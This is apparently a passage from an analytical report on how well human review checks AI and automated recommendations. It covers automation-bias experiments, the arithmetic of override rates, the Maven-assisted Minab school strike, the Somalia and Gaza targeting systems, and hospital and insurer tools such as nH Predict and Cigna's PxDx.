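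The remaining differences probably come largely from how often the machine was wrong. Skitka's computer handled 88% of events correctly. The advice was wrong about half the time at West Point and for the Pakistani doctors who received the flawed set. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. That fits the previous section's argument that better advice makes checking less worthwhile. Institutions rarely buy software that is wrong half the time, so experiments with many planted errors may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work.

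Workload matters too, and none of these studies had people spend a whole shift approving hundreds of recommendations, nearly all of them correct. Skitka's students had to keep steering while they checked the gauges. The Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no patients waiting. The cadets had only seconds to look at each aircraft, but they classified just ten in a survey that took about twelve minutes.

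People's decisions also depend on which mistake they would be blamed for. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer who approves a strike that kills a family has done something terrible, but in a simulation nothing is lost by declining to strike. We would therefore expect officers in a simulation to be cautious about high collateral damage, whatever they think of algorithms. In a real campaign, with a superior asking why a target escaped, they might instead feel pressure to approve strikes.

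The same tendency is less reassuring when software recommends doing nothing. A radiologist who leaves a low-scoring scan in the queue has taken no visible action. If people blame themselves less for omissions, they have less reason to overrule the software when it fails to raise an alarm. None of the military experiments tested this.

Knowing more about AI may make people rely on its advice more or less. Kahn and colleagues drew their civilians from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2024). In that survey, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their grasp of it. If that pattern holds, a short introduction to AI could make some users more trusting. This is one reason to be wary of treating a training certificate as evidence of oversight.

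People's survey answers can also differ from what they do on the job. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine gave the right answer on the questionnaire. Personnel approving imaginary strikes know that nobody will die and that researchers will study their choices, which may make them more careful or more careless than usual. The experiments can establish that people are capable of both errors and that the conditions matter, but not how often each error occurs in a particular hospital or headquarters.

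*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. This problem is acute in research on reliance. The Pakistani doctors used a model that its maker has since replaced several times, and the civilians in the aircraft study answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Findings based on planted errors stay relevant longer than measurements of a model's natural errors, because researchers choose the planted errors, but people's habits of trust still change as the machines do.

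### Reading an override rate

Institutions seldom plant errors in their own systems. They usually calculate an override rate from a log of staff decisions instead. A low rate is easy to misread, as noted earlier, and so is a rate that looks healthy.

Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Then

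override rate = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*.

The most important number for oversight is *c*, but the log records only the total, which many combinations of *w*, *c* and *f* could produce.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a correct recommendation always produces a wrong decision.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
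|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The first two reviewers both override recommendations at the same rate as the machine makes errors. One removes four fifths of the errors, while the other nearly doubles them, which is worse than approving everything. Either reviewer would satisfy a rule that staff must override at least 10 per cent of recommendations.

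In Skitka's experiment, a computer gave each student 94 instructions, six of them wrong. On average, students disobeyed about seven, of which about two were wrong and five were right. They obeyed the other four wrong instructions. A manager who knew only that 6.4 per cent of the instructions were wrong and that students disobeyed 7.5 per cent might mistakenly conclude that they were supervising the computer rather well.

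The log would omit the six events for which the computer made no recommendation, because there was nothing to override. Triage software logs omit such cases too, so the override rate stays the same however many cases the software fails to flag.

Changes in the rate over time are no easier to interpret. If overrides fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent over a year, the supplier may have improved the software, the staff may have given up checking, or managers may have started demanding a written reason for each override. The reverse also holds: a rise could follow from better training or from a bad update. (Override rates from welfare offices, police forces and courts come up in a later section, and they need the same care.)

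Knowing that a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation does not tell us why. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it can hide several causes, and warns that the usual responses, training and changes of procedure, do not address all of them. One caseworker may have approved a wrong suspension without opening the file. Another may have read the file carefully, but it lacked the document that would have exposed the error. A third may have seen the error and let it pass because overriding the recommendation meant arguing with a manager. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, and more training would help at most the first caseworker.

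To tell good judgement from bias, an institution needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice, and which answer was right. The cadets' first answers showed what they would have decided alone. The right answer is harder to get outside an experiment, because institutions often learn the truth only about the cases where somebody disagreed with the machine. If the fire inspectors accept the low score for the building with the chained exit and no fire breaks out, the log will show that the recommendation was correct and that they were right to follow it.

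## What happened when commanders kept the final decision on AI-proposed targets?

An army may never find out which of the recommendations it approved were wrong. One wrong target that did come to light was an elementary school in Minab, Iran. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. It had gone through a targeting process built around the Maven Smart System, in which people kept the final decision.

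### From data feed to proposed strike

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, said in an interview that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel and intelligence officer who ran it, was exasperated by poor record-keeping in Iraq and Afghanistan (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). She said he wanted to take AI straight to the people who run operations instead of passing it through the intelligence staff.

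Project Maven first worked on computer vision, software that detects people and vehicles in drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over its part in targeting, and Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Palantir's Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command now uses, puts the various feeds on one screen.

Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, by Manson's count, including satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. Computer vision marks possible targets, and large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents. Maven can then suggest targets, help staff rank them and compare ways of striking them, including the fuel and munitions each needs. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in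 a single program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes.

Analysts and imagery specialists supply intelligence to the software. Targeteers (staff who select and prepare targets), lawyers and commanders then review its output, and a crew launches the weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, or Centcom, the headquarters that ran the Iran campaign. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports him as saying that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing in the reporting on Minab shows that software launched or ordered a strike by itself. By the definitions used so far, Maven proposes targets, and an approval gate stands between the proposal and the weapon.

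Pressure on that approval step has grown. According to Manson's account in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Under the earlier time budget, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would require 125 reviewers.

Centcom reported striking only a small fraction of the number of targets Maven could process. *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, from Vision of Humanity, gives Centcom's figures as 1,000 targets hit on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 320 a day. Careful review may have kept the number down, but a shortage of missiles or worthwhile targets could equally explain it.

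Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to favour it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. He could see little of why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and the suggestions he accepted may have been sound. Accepting a potential target doesn't authorise a strike, but someone later in the process receives a list that a trained person has accepted and may reasonably assume that he investigated the targets.

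### How a school became a first-day target

The fullest account of Minab, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), comes from officials directly involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so the findings below are the officials' descriptions of it, which outsiders cannot check against the text.

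The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American intelligence had classified the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility before its use changed. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances, separating it from the base. The school operated openly, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

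In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged comments about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database that targeting staff use. The old classification stayed in place for seven more years.

NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports in *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Staff may have had a poor image, or an adequate one in which they noticed nothing odd. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

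At the end of February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with its uncorrected label, along with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

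The software made this pace possible, but the White House set the deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from haste in the middle of a battle, especially when a country has chosen to start the operation. A soldier under fire may have no time to check a target, but no enemy was forcing Centcom to strike by a certain date, and it was working from a label that was years old.

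Specialists in civilian harm mitigation might have asked what the building was now used for. The Biden administration built up teams of these specialists after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes their approach, which was to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

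Nobody from the Centcom team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never required. It is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about this site. A specialist mapping the civilian surroundings would have looked for schools, but might have started from the same database.

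Finally, the officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has explained where that expectation came from. If the officials are right, these people made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds. Counts of the dead vary:

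| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's investigation, September 2026 | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state television, July 2026 | 168 | no separate figure |
| Early press reports, March 2026 | more than 175 | no separate figure |

The most detailed figure is the prosecutor's, which DeCamp (2026) quotes in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Besides the pupils, it includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives the figure of 168. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* gives the earliest and highest figure, which covers pupils and staff.

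The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*) that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although officials called it all but complete. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release to legislators or the public. There was no sign of publication by early December.

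### Blaming the data or the software

Six months before the officials' account appeared, Albergotti reported the opposite view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed humans rather than AI. By their account, analysts had missed changes in satellite pictures and had missed or failed to record public information about a school at the site. Reuters found that information in Iranian business listings. By the same account, AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake, because software can compare images pixel by pixel and read far more than any analyst.

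Albergotti's sources also thought Maven's AI had little to do with choosing the site. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably on a list that Centcom had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they could have asked for a computer vision analysis of the images, but nobody has established whether they did.

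Other early reports are less clear about where the target came from. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Centcom assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also quotes the New York Times on officials who blamed "human error in wartime". The inquiry's later account suggests how both could be true: people supplied the wrong label, staff put the site into Maven, and Maven's output recommended it for the first day. The software helped raise the school's priority, but it probably did not first identify the school as a target.

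Everybody agrees that the intelligence was out of date. Better software might have caught the error, as Albergotti argues, and some staff apparently believed they already had that software. The dispute is over whether this belief made them check less. Only the inquiry's officials claim to know, and they have not said how many people held the belief or at which stage of review.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed at Minab. This is compatible with the officials' account, since Maven may have worked exactly as the contract required while its users thought the contract required more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that such misunderstandings are not uncommon. They could lead the company to assume that the government was checking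 the data while some government staff assumed that Maven was doing so.

After the strike on the school, Palantir added the kind of check that those staff had expected. According to a person familiar with the work, new tools in Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools have already caught some anomalies. If this description is accurate, one part of the platform now restrains another.

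The value of automated target checks depends on numbers that nobody has published, such as how many faulty targets the tools miss. The checks may also make human reviewers less careful, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Personnel who once wrongly expected Maven to catch stale data would now be right at least some of the time.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, and its terrible outcome draws attention to everything that preceded it. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and *The Intercept* published a comparison that covers more strikes. In *The Intercept*'s version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

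Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the deaths per strike below are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
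| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The rise from one in seven to one in five could also be due to chance, because the numbers are small, with roughly nine strikes in the earlier period and thirty-odd in the later one.

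The larger problem with blaming Maven is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI.

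To separate the causes, an analyst would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used it. Centcom did tell Airwars that it had no indication of AI in the targeting of one strike, on 2 February 2024, but one answer is not enough for a comparison. *The Intercept* itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

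Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page archived in 2025, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that American forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as at least fair. The two periods in the comparison total at least 104 deaths in only four years, so the comparison seems to include weaker reports or later revisions. This matters little if Airwars treated both periods alike, but a change in how thoroughly people reported strikes would distort the trend. American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

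So we can't conclude from the figures that Maven caused more deaths, or that it failed to prevent any, since the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without it. But the figures do make it harder to claim with confidence that Maven made strikes safer. Some people who work on civilian protection still hope AI will do so. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that AI could help militaries improve their record.

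In October 2019, a US ground commander in Syria called in an attack on a vehicle that Maven's computer vision had detected and human observers had missed. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and the vehicle was about 300 metres away. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

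The commander made that decision, but he would not have faced it if the software had not found the vehicle. Early Maven models were also often inaccurate. According to Manson's book, their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10. At Barisha the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

### Lavender and the Gospel

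The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a second system, Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that it marked individuals as suspected militants, including as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that officers used its output despite knowing it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

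Together, those figures would mean that about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who worked in civil defence or happened to share a militant's name.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that, according to an Israeli intelligence official, an officer must sign off on any recommendation from such systems. The military said in the same report that its tools had made targeting more accurate.

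The military could have required an officer to sign off on each target even if officers spent only 20 seconds doing so. But nobody could independently examine a target in 20 seconds, so either the officers or the military must be wrong about what usually happened, or practice varied between units and weeks. The officers were few and anonymous, and the military has an obvious interest in its own version. The replica experiment described earlier can't show what Israeli personnel did under orders to produce targets quickly.

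### What approval could stop

Humans had the power to reject the target at Minab. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. An analyst, a lawyer or a commander could each have stopped the strike by raising the point. That power to refuse is the condition for a meaningful limit that institutions most like to advertise. But the reviewers lacked the information they needed to use it, and probably the time.

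The number of people in the chain gave less protection than it seemed to. If six reviewers investigated independently and each had an even chance of spotting a wrong target, only one wrong target in 64 would get past all of them. But if all six relied only on the same outdated label, every target with that fault would get through, and a seventh reviewer doing the same would make no difference. Catching the error depends on someone in the chain checking a different source, such as a recent photograph or a business directory.

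Someone who approves a strike may also have checked less than they think. A lawyer reviewing a strike on a naval facility can soundly weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, but the conclusion holds only if the target is a naval facility. The Israeli officers, if their account is accurate, confirmed that a target was male and thereby approved a claim that he was a militant. A signature records that someone agreed to the strike, but not which facts that person checked.

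Neither military is known to publish how many proposed targets its people rejected, or how many of the rejected targets were wrong. Without those figures, nobody can say how often human approval works, and the cases that become public are mostly failures. A careful reviewer may have removed other schools with old military labels from the list in the last week of February.

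## What happened when hospitals and insurers used AI to sort and advise?

Hospitals are more likely than armies to learn which machine recommendations were wrong, because a patient with a missed cancer usually comes back. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to care with or without the software and compare the results.

### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A trial there tested whether software could select the scans that needed a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to double reading or to a system in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and on the riskier scans the software also marked suspicious areas. People still decided which women to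 call back for tests.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in *The Lancet*. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due, so these cancers are the best available sign of what the screening missed.

| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
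| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interim results had already shown a 44 per cent cut in the number of readings, and false alarms were about equally common in the two groups. The 12 per cent drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the researchers ruled out a rise of more than 20 per cent, as they had set out to do. So the software gained a good deal of power over radiologists' attention, and the women were no worse off on these measures.

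The detection figures probably overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, about equally many in each should have been developing cancer. Most of the extra cancers found must therefore have been ones that would have surfaced after the two-year interval or would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but women with the second kind are treated unnecessarily. The trial has not yet shown whether using the software reduces deaths.

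The trial also tested two changes at once. The software's triage removed second readers, and its marks pointed the remaining readers to suspicious areas. The marks may have produced the extra detections while the triage produced the savings, so a hospital that bought only the triage couldn't count on the same result.

By design, every scan went to a radiologist, even those with the lowest scores, which limited the effect of a wrong score. The fire inspectorate described earlier, by contrast, did not visit low-scoring buildings.

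### Alerts that changed little

Accurate software can also make hardly any difference. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the emergency service in Copenhagen ran a program that monitored calls and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. In a randomized trial, dispatchers saw the alert on half of the 5,242 flagged calls (Blomberg et al., 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*).

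Only 654 of those calls involved a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also recognised the arrests no faster when they saw the alert.

Many of the alerts were redundant because the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest anyway. But in 22 cases the software correctly flagged a cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher could see the alert but still did not recognise the arrest. This looks like algorithm aversion, and it may have been reasonable. Seven alerts in eight were false, so a dispatcher who acted on all of them would often have told callers to give chest compressions to people whose hearts were beating.

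The trial is out of date as a test of the technology, because speech recognition and language models have since improved enormously, but later work helps explain its result. Byrsell and colleagues, using recordings of Swedish calls, found that similar software could recognise more arrests than dispatchers did in the first minute. That study measured what the software could detect, and the Danish trial had already shown that dispatchers might not act on its alerts. Zicari and colleagues, who assessed the Copenhagen system later in 2021, noted that dispatchers could not see why it had raised an alert, so they had little basis for judging the alert when they disagreed with it. Copenhagen was using the system by then despite the trial's result.

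### When a veto lowers accuracy

A person's veto can do more harm than good if the software is much better than the person checking it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the research system that chooses questions and tests in a diagnostic case, may already be that much better than physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared it with generalist physicians. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

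Suppose the system diagnoses 100 of the hard cases, getting 83 right and 17 wrong, and a physician then reviews them. She overrules ten of the right answers and corrects six of the 17 wrong ones, about the same share as she would get right by herself. That leaves 79 correct diagnoses, far more than she would reach alone but fewer than the system would reach without her.

More generally, let *m* be the share of cases the system gets right, *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils and *r* the share of its wrong answers that she repairs. Her veto raises accuracy only if

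(1 − *m*)*r* > *mf*.

To avoid making the results less accurate, a doctor checking software that is right 83 per cent of the time must be nearly five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, she must be nineteen times as likely. She may not reach even the lower ratio, because the cases the software gets wrong may be hard for her too. In the planted-error trials, doctors also let many wrong answers through.

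Microsoft's comparison did not test physicians who could veto the system, so this arithmetic is hypothetical. The cases were also simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the system, describes a language model that held the case file, released findings on request and made up plausible results for tests that the real doctors had never ordered. Nobody had to examine a frightened patient or notice inconsistencies in the history. Journal cases have already been solved, and hardly any involve people who turn out to have nothing much wrong with them.

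An accuracy score also counts every wrong diagnosis equally. A physician who lowers average accuracy by a few points might still be worth having if she stops the one diagnosis that would lead to a needless amputation. It would make sense to let her veto dangerous treatments but require her to reconsider before she replaces the system's diagnosis with her own.

### A guide, or a target

Insurers also sort patients, and most of the evidence about how they do it comes from lawsuits and government investigators. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care.

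nH Predict, the tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million others. The health news site STAT began its 2023 investigation, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces, with an 85-year-old woman who had a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, a smaller company called Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

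The families of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors, set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. None of this has been proved in court. The allegation about the target comes from STAT. In Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT's reporters say UnitedHealth and naviHealth had repeatedly told them the algorithm was only a guide.

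On a 17-day stay, 1 per cent is about four hours. No nurse could hold every patient to that, but STAT describes an overall target, which would allow a long stay if short ones offset it. An overall target is more reasonable than a limit on each patient, but it still puts pressure on the reviewer. If the projection is the median stay of similar patients, half of them will need longer even when the forecast is perfect, and a nurse who gives one of them six extra days has to make up for it with shorter stays for other patients.

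UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's lawyers say that a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help set the date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for care. On that date the coordinator either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. Only a physician can deny care, and according to the lawyers the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

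If the company's account is accurate, the approval step is in the right place, because care continues unless a physician stops it. But the software still helps determine when someone asks whether the patient should leave. A patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage that day, while a similar patient reviewed on day 20 has six more days to recover. Coordinators can change the date, but the alleged target would give them a reason not to.

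So the two sides' accounts conflict less than they seem to. A physician could sign every denial while the projection and the target determined which patients' files reached the physician, and when. Judging how much authority the software had would require knowing how often physicians refused to deny a referred case, how long they spent on each one, and whether they could see the projection, but that information is not public.

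A magistrate judge's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about care, and of how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. It does not have to produce the source code, the data or the tool's rules. The plaintiffs lose little by this, because evidence that a nurse was afraid to ignore the tool's projection might appear in her performance review but not in the code.

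The judge expressly did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, the plaintiffs say the tool was the primary deciding factor, and the company says physicians made the decisions. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

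The latest known ruling, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, leaves these issues unresolved. It lets UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which broadly bars customers from suing over regulator-approved prices. The plaintiffs seek damages partly for overpaid premiums. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a timetable under which the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, but that date may have changed.

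### What successful appeals can prove

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The plaintiffs infer this from their belief that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. But people appeal the denials they think are wrong, so the reversals are weak evidence about the rest. The plaintiffs also put the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2 per cent, but the source cited in their footnote is a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans that people under 65 buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

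*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives better figures. It covers requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed. The reversal rate for refusals by naviHealth was 97 per cent. Two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, that it had reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed refusals.

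Patients appealed 18 of every 100 refusals and won 17 of those appeals. Nobody knows how many of the other 82 refusals would have been overturned, so the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, because it may rest on a document the reviewer never had. Still, the first review is not working well when the insurer reverses about 19 out of 20 refusals that patients appeal.

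People may have refused these admission requests without using nH Predict. UnitedHealth's lawyers say that coordinators stopped using it for such requests in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an earlier report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, similarly does not establish whether automation led UnitedHealthcare to refuse more care. The staff found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while its rate for all kinds of care barely changed. The company was automating its reviews over the same years. Refusals rose in one early test of a model that sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those for staff to review. According to the company's minutes, this was because the original reviewers had missed evidence, which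 might be true. The subcommittee staff called the figures troubling whether software or human discretion had produced them.

UnitedHealth evidently refuses a great deal of care without using nH Predict, which is a reason to doubt that the software was the main cause. The company does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals, and the magistrate judge accepted its evidence on this. Yet according to the senators' letter, the company refused 66 per cent of requests for admission to those hospitals in June 2024, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers.

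### Signing in 1.2 seconds

The dispute over Cigna, another large insurer, involves much simpler software. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica article by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, described a system called PxDx. It compared the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two didn't match the company's list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

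At 1.2 seconds per claim, the reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have taken at five minutes per claim. No doctor can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so on these figures the doctors' signatures did nothing to limit the software.

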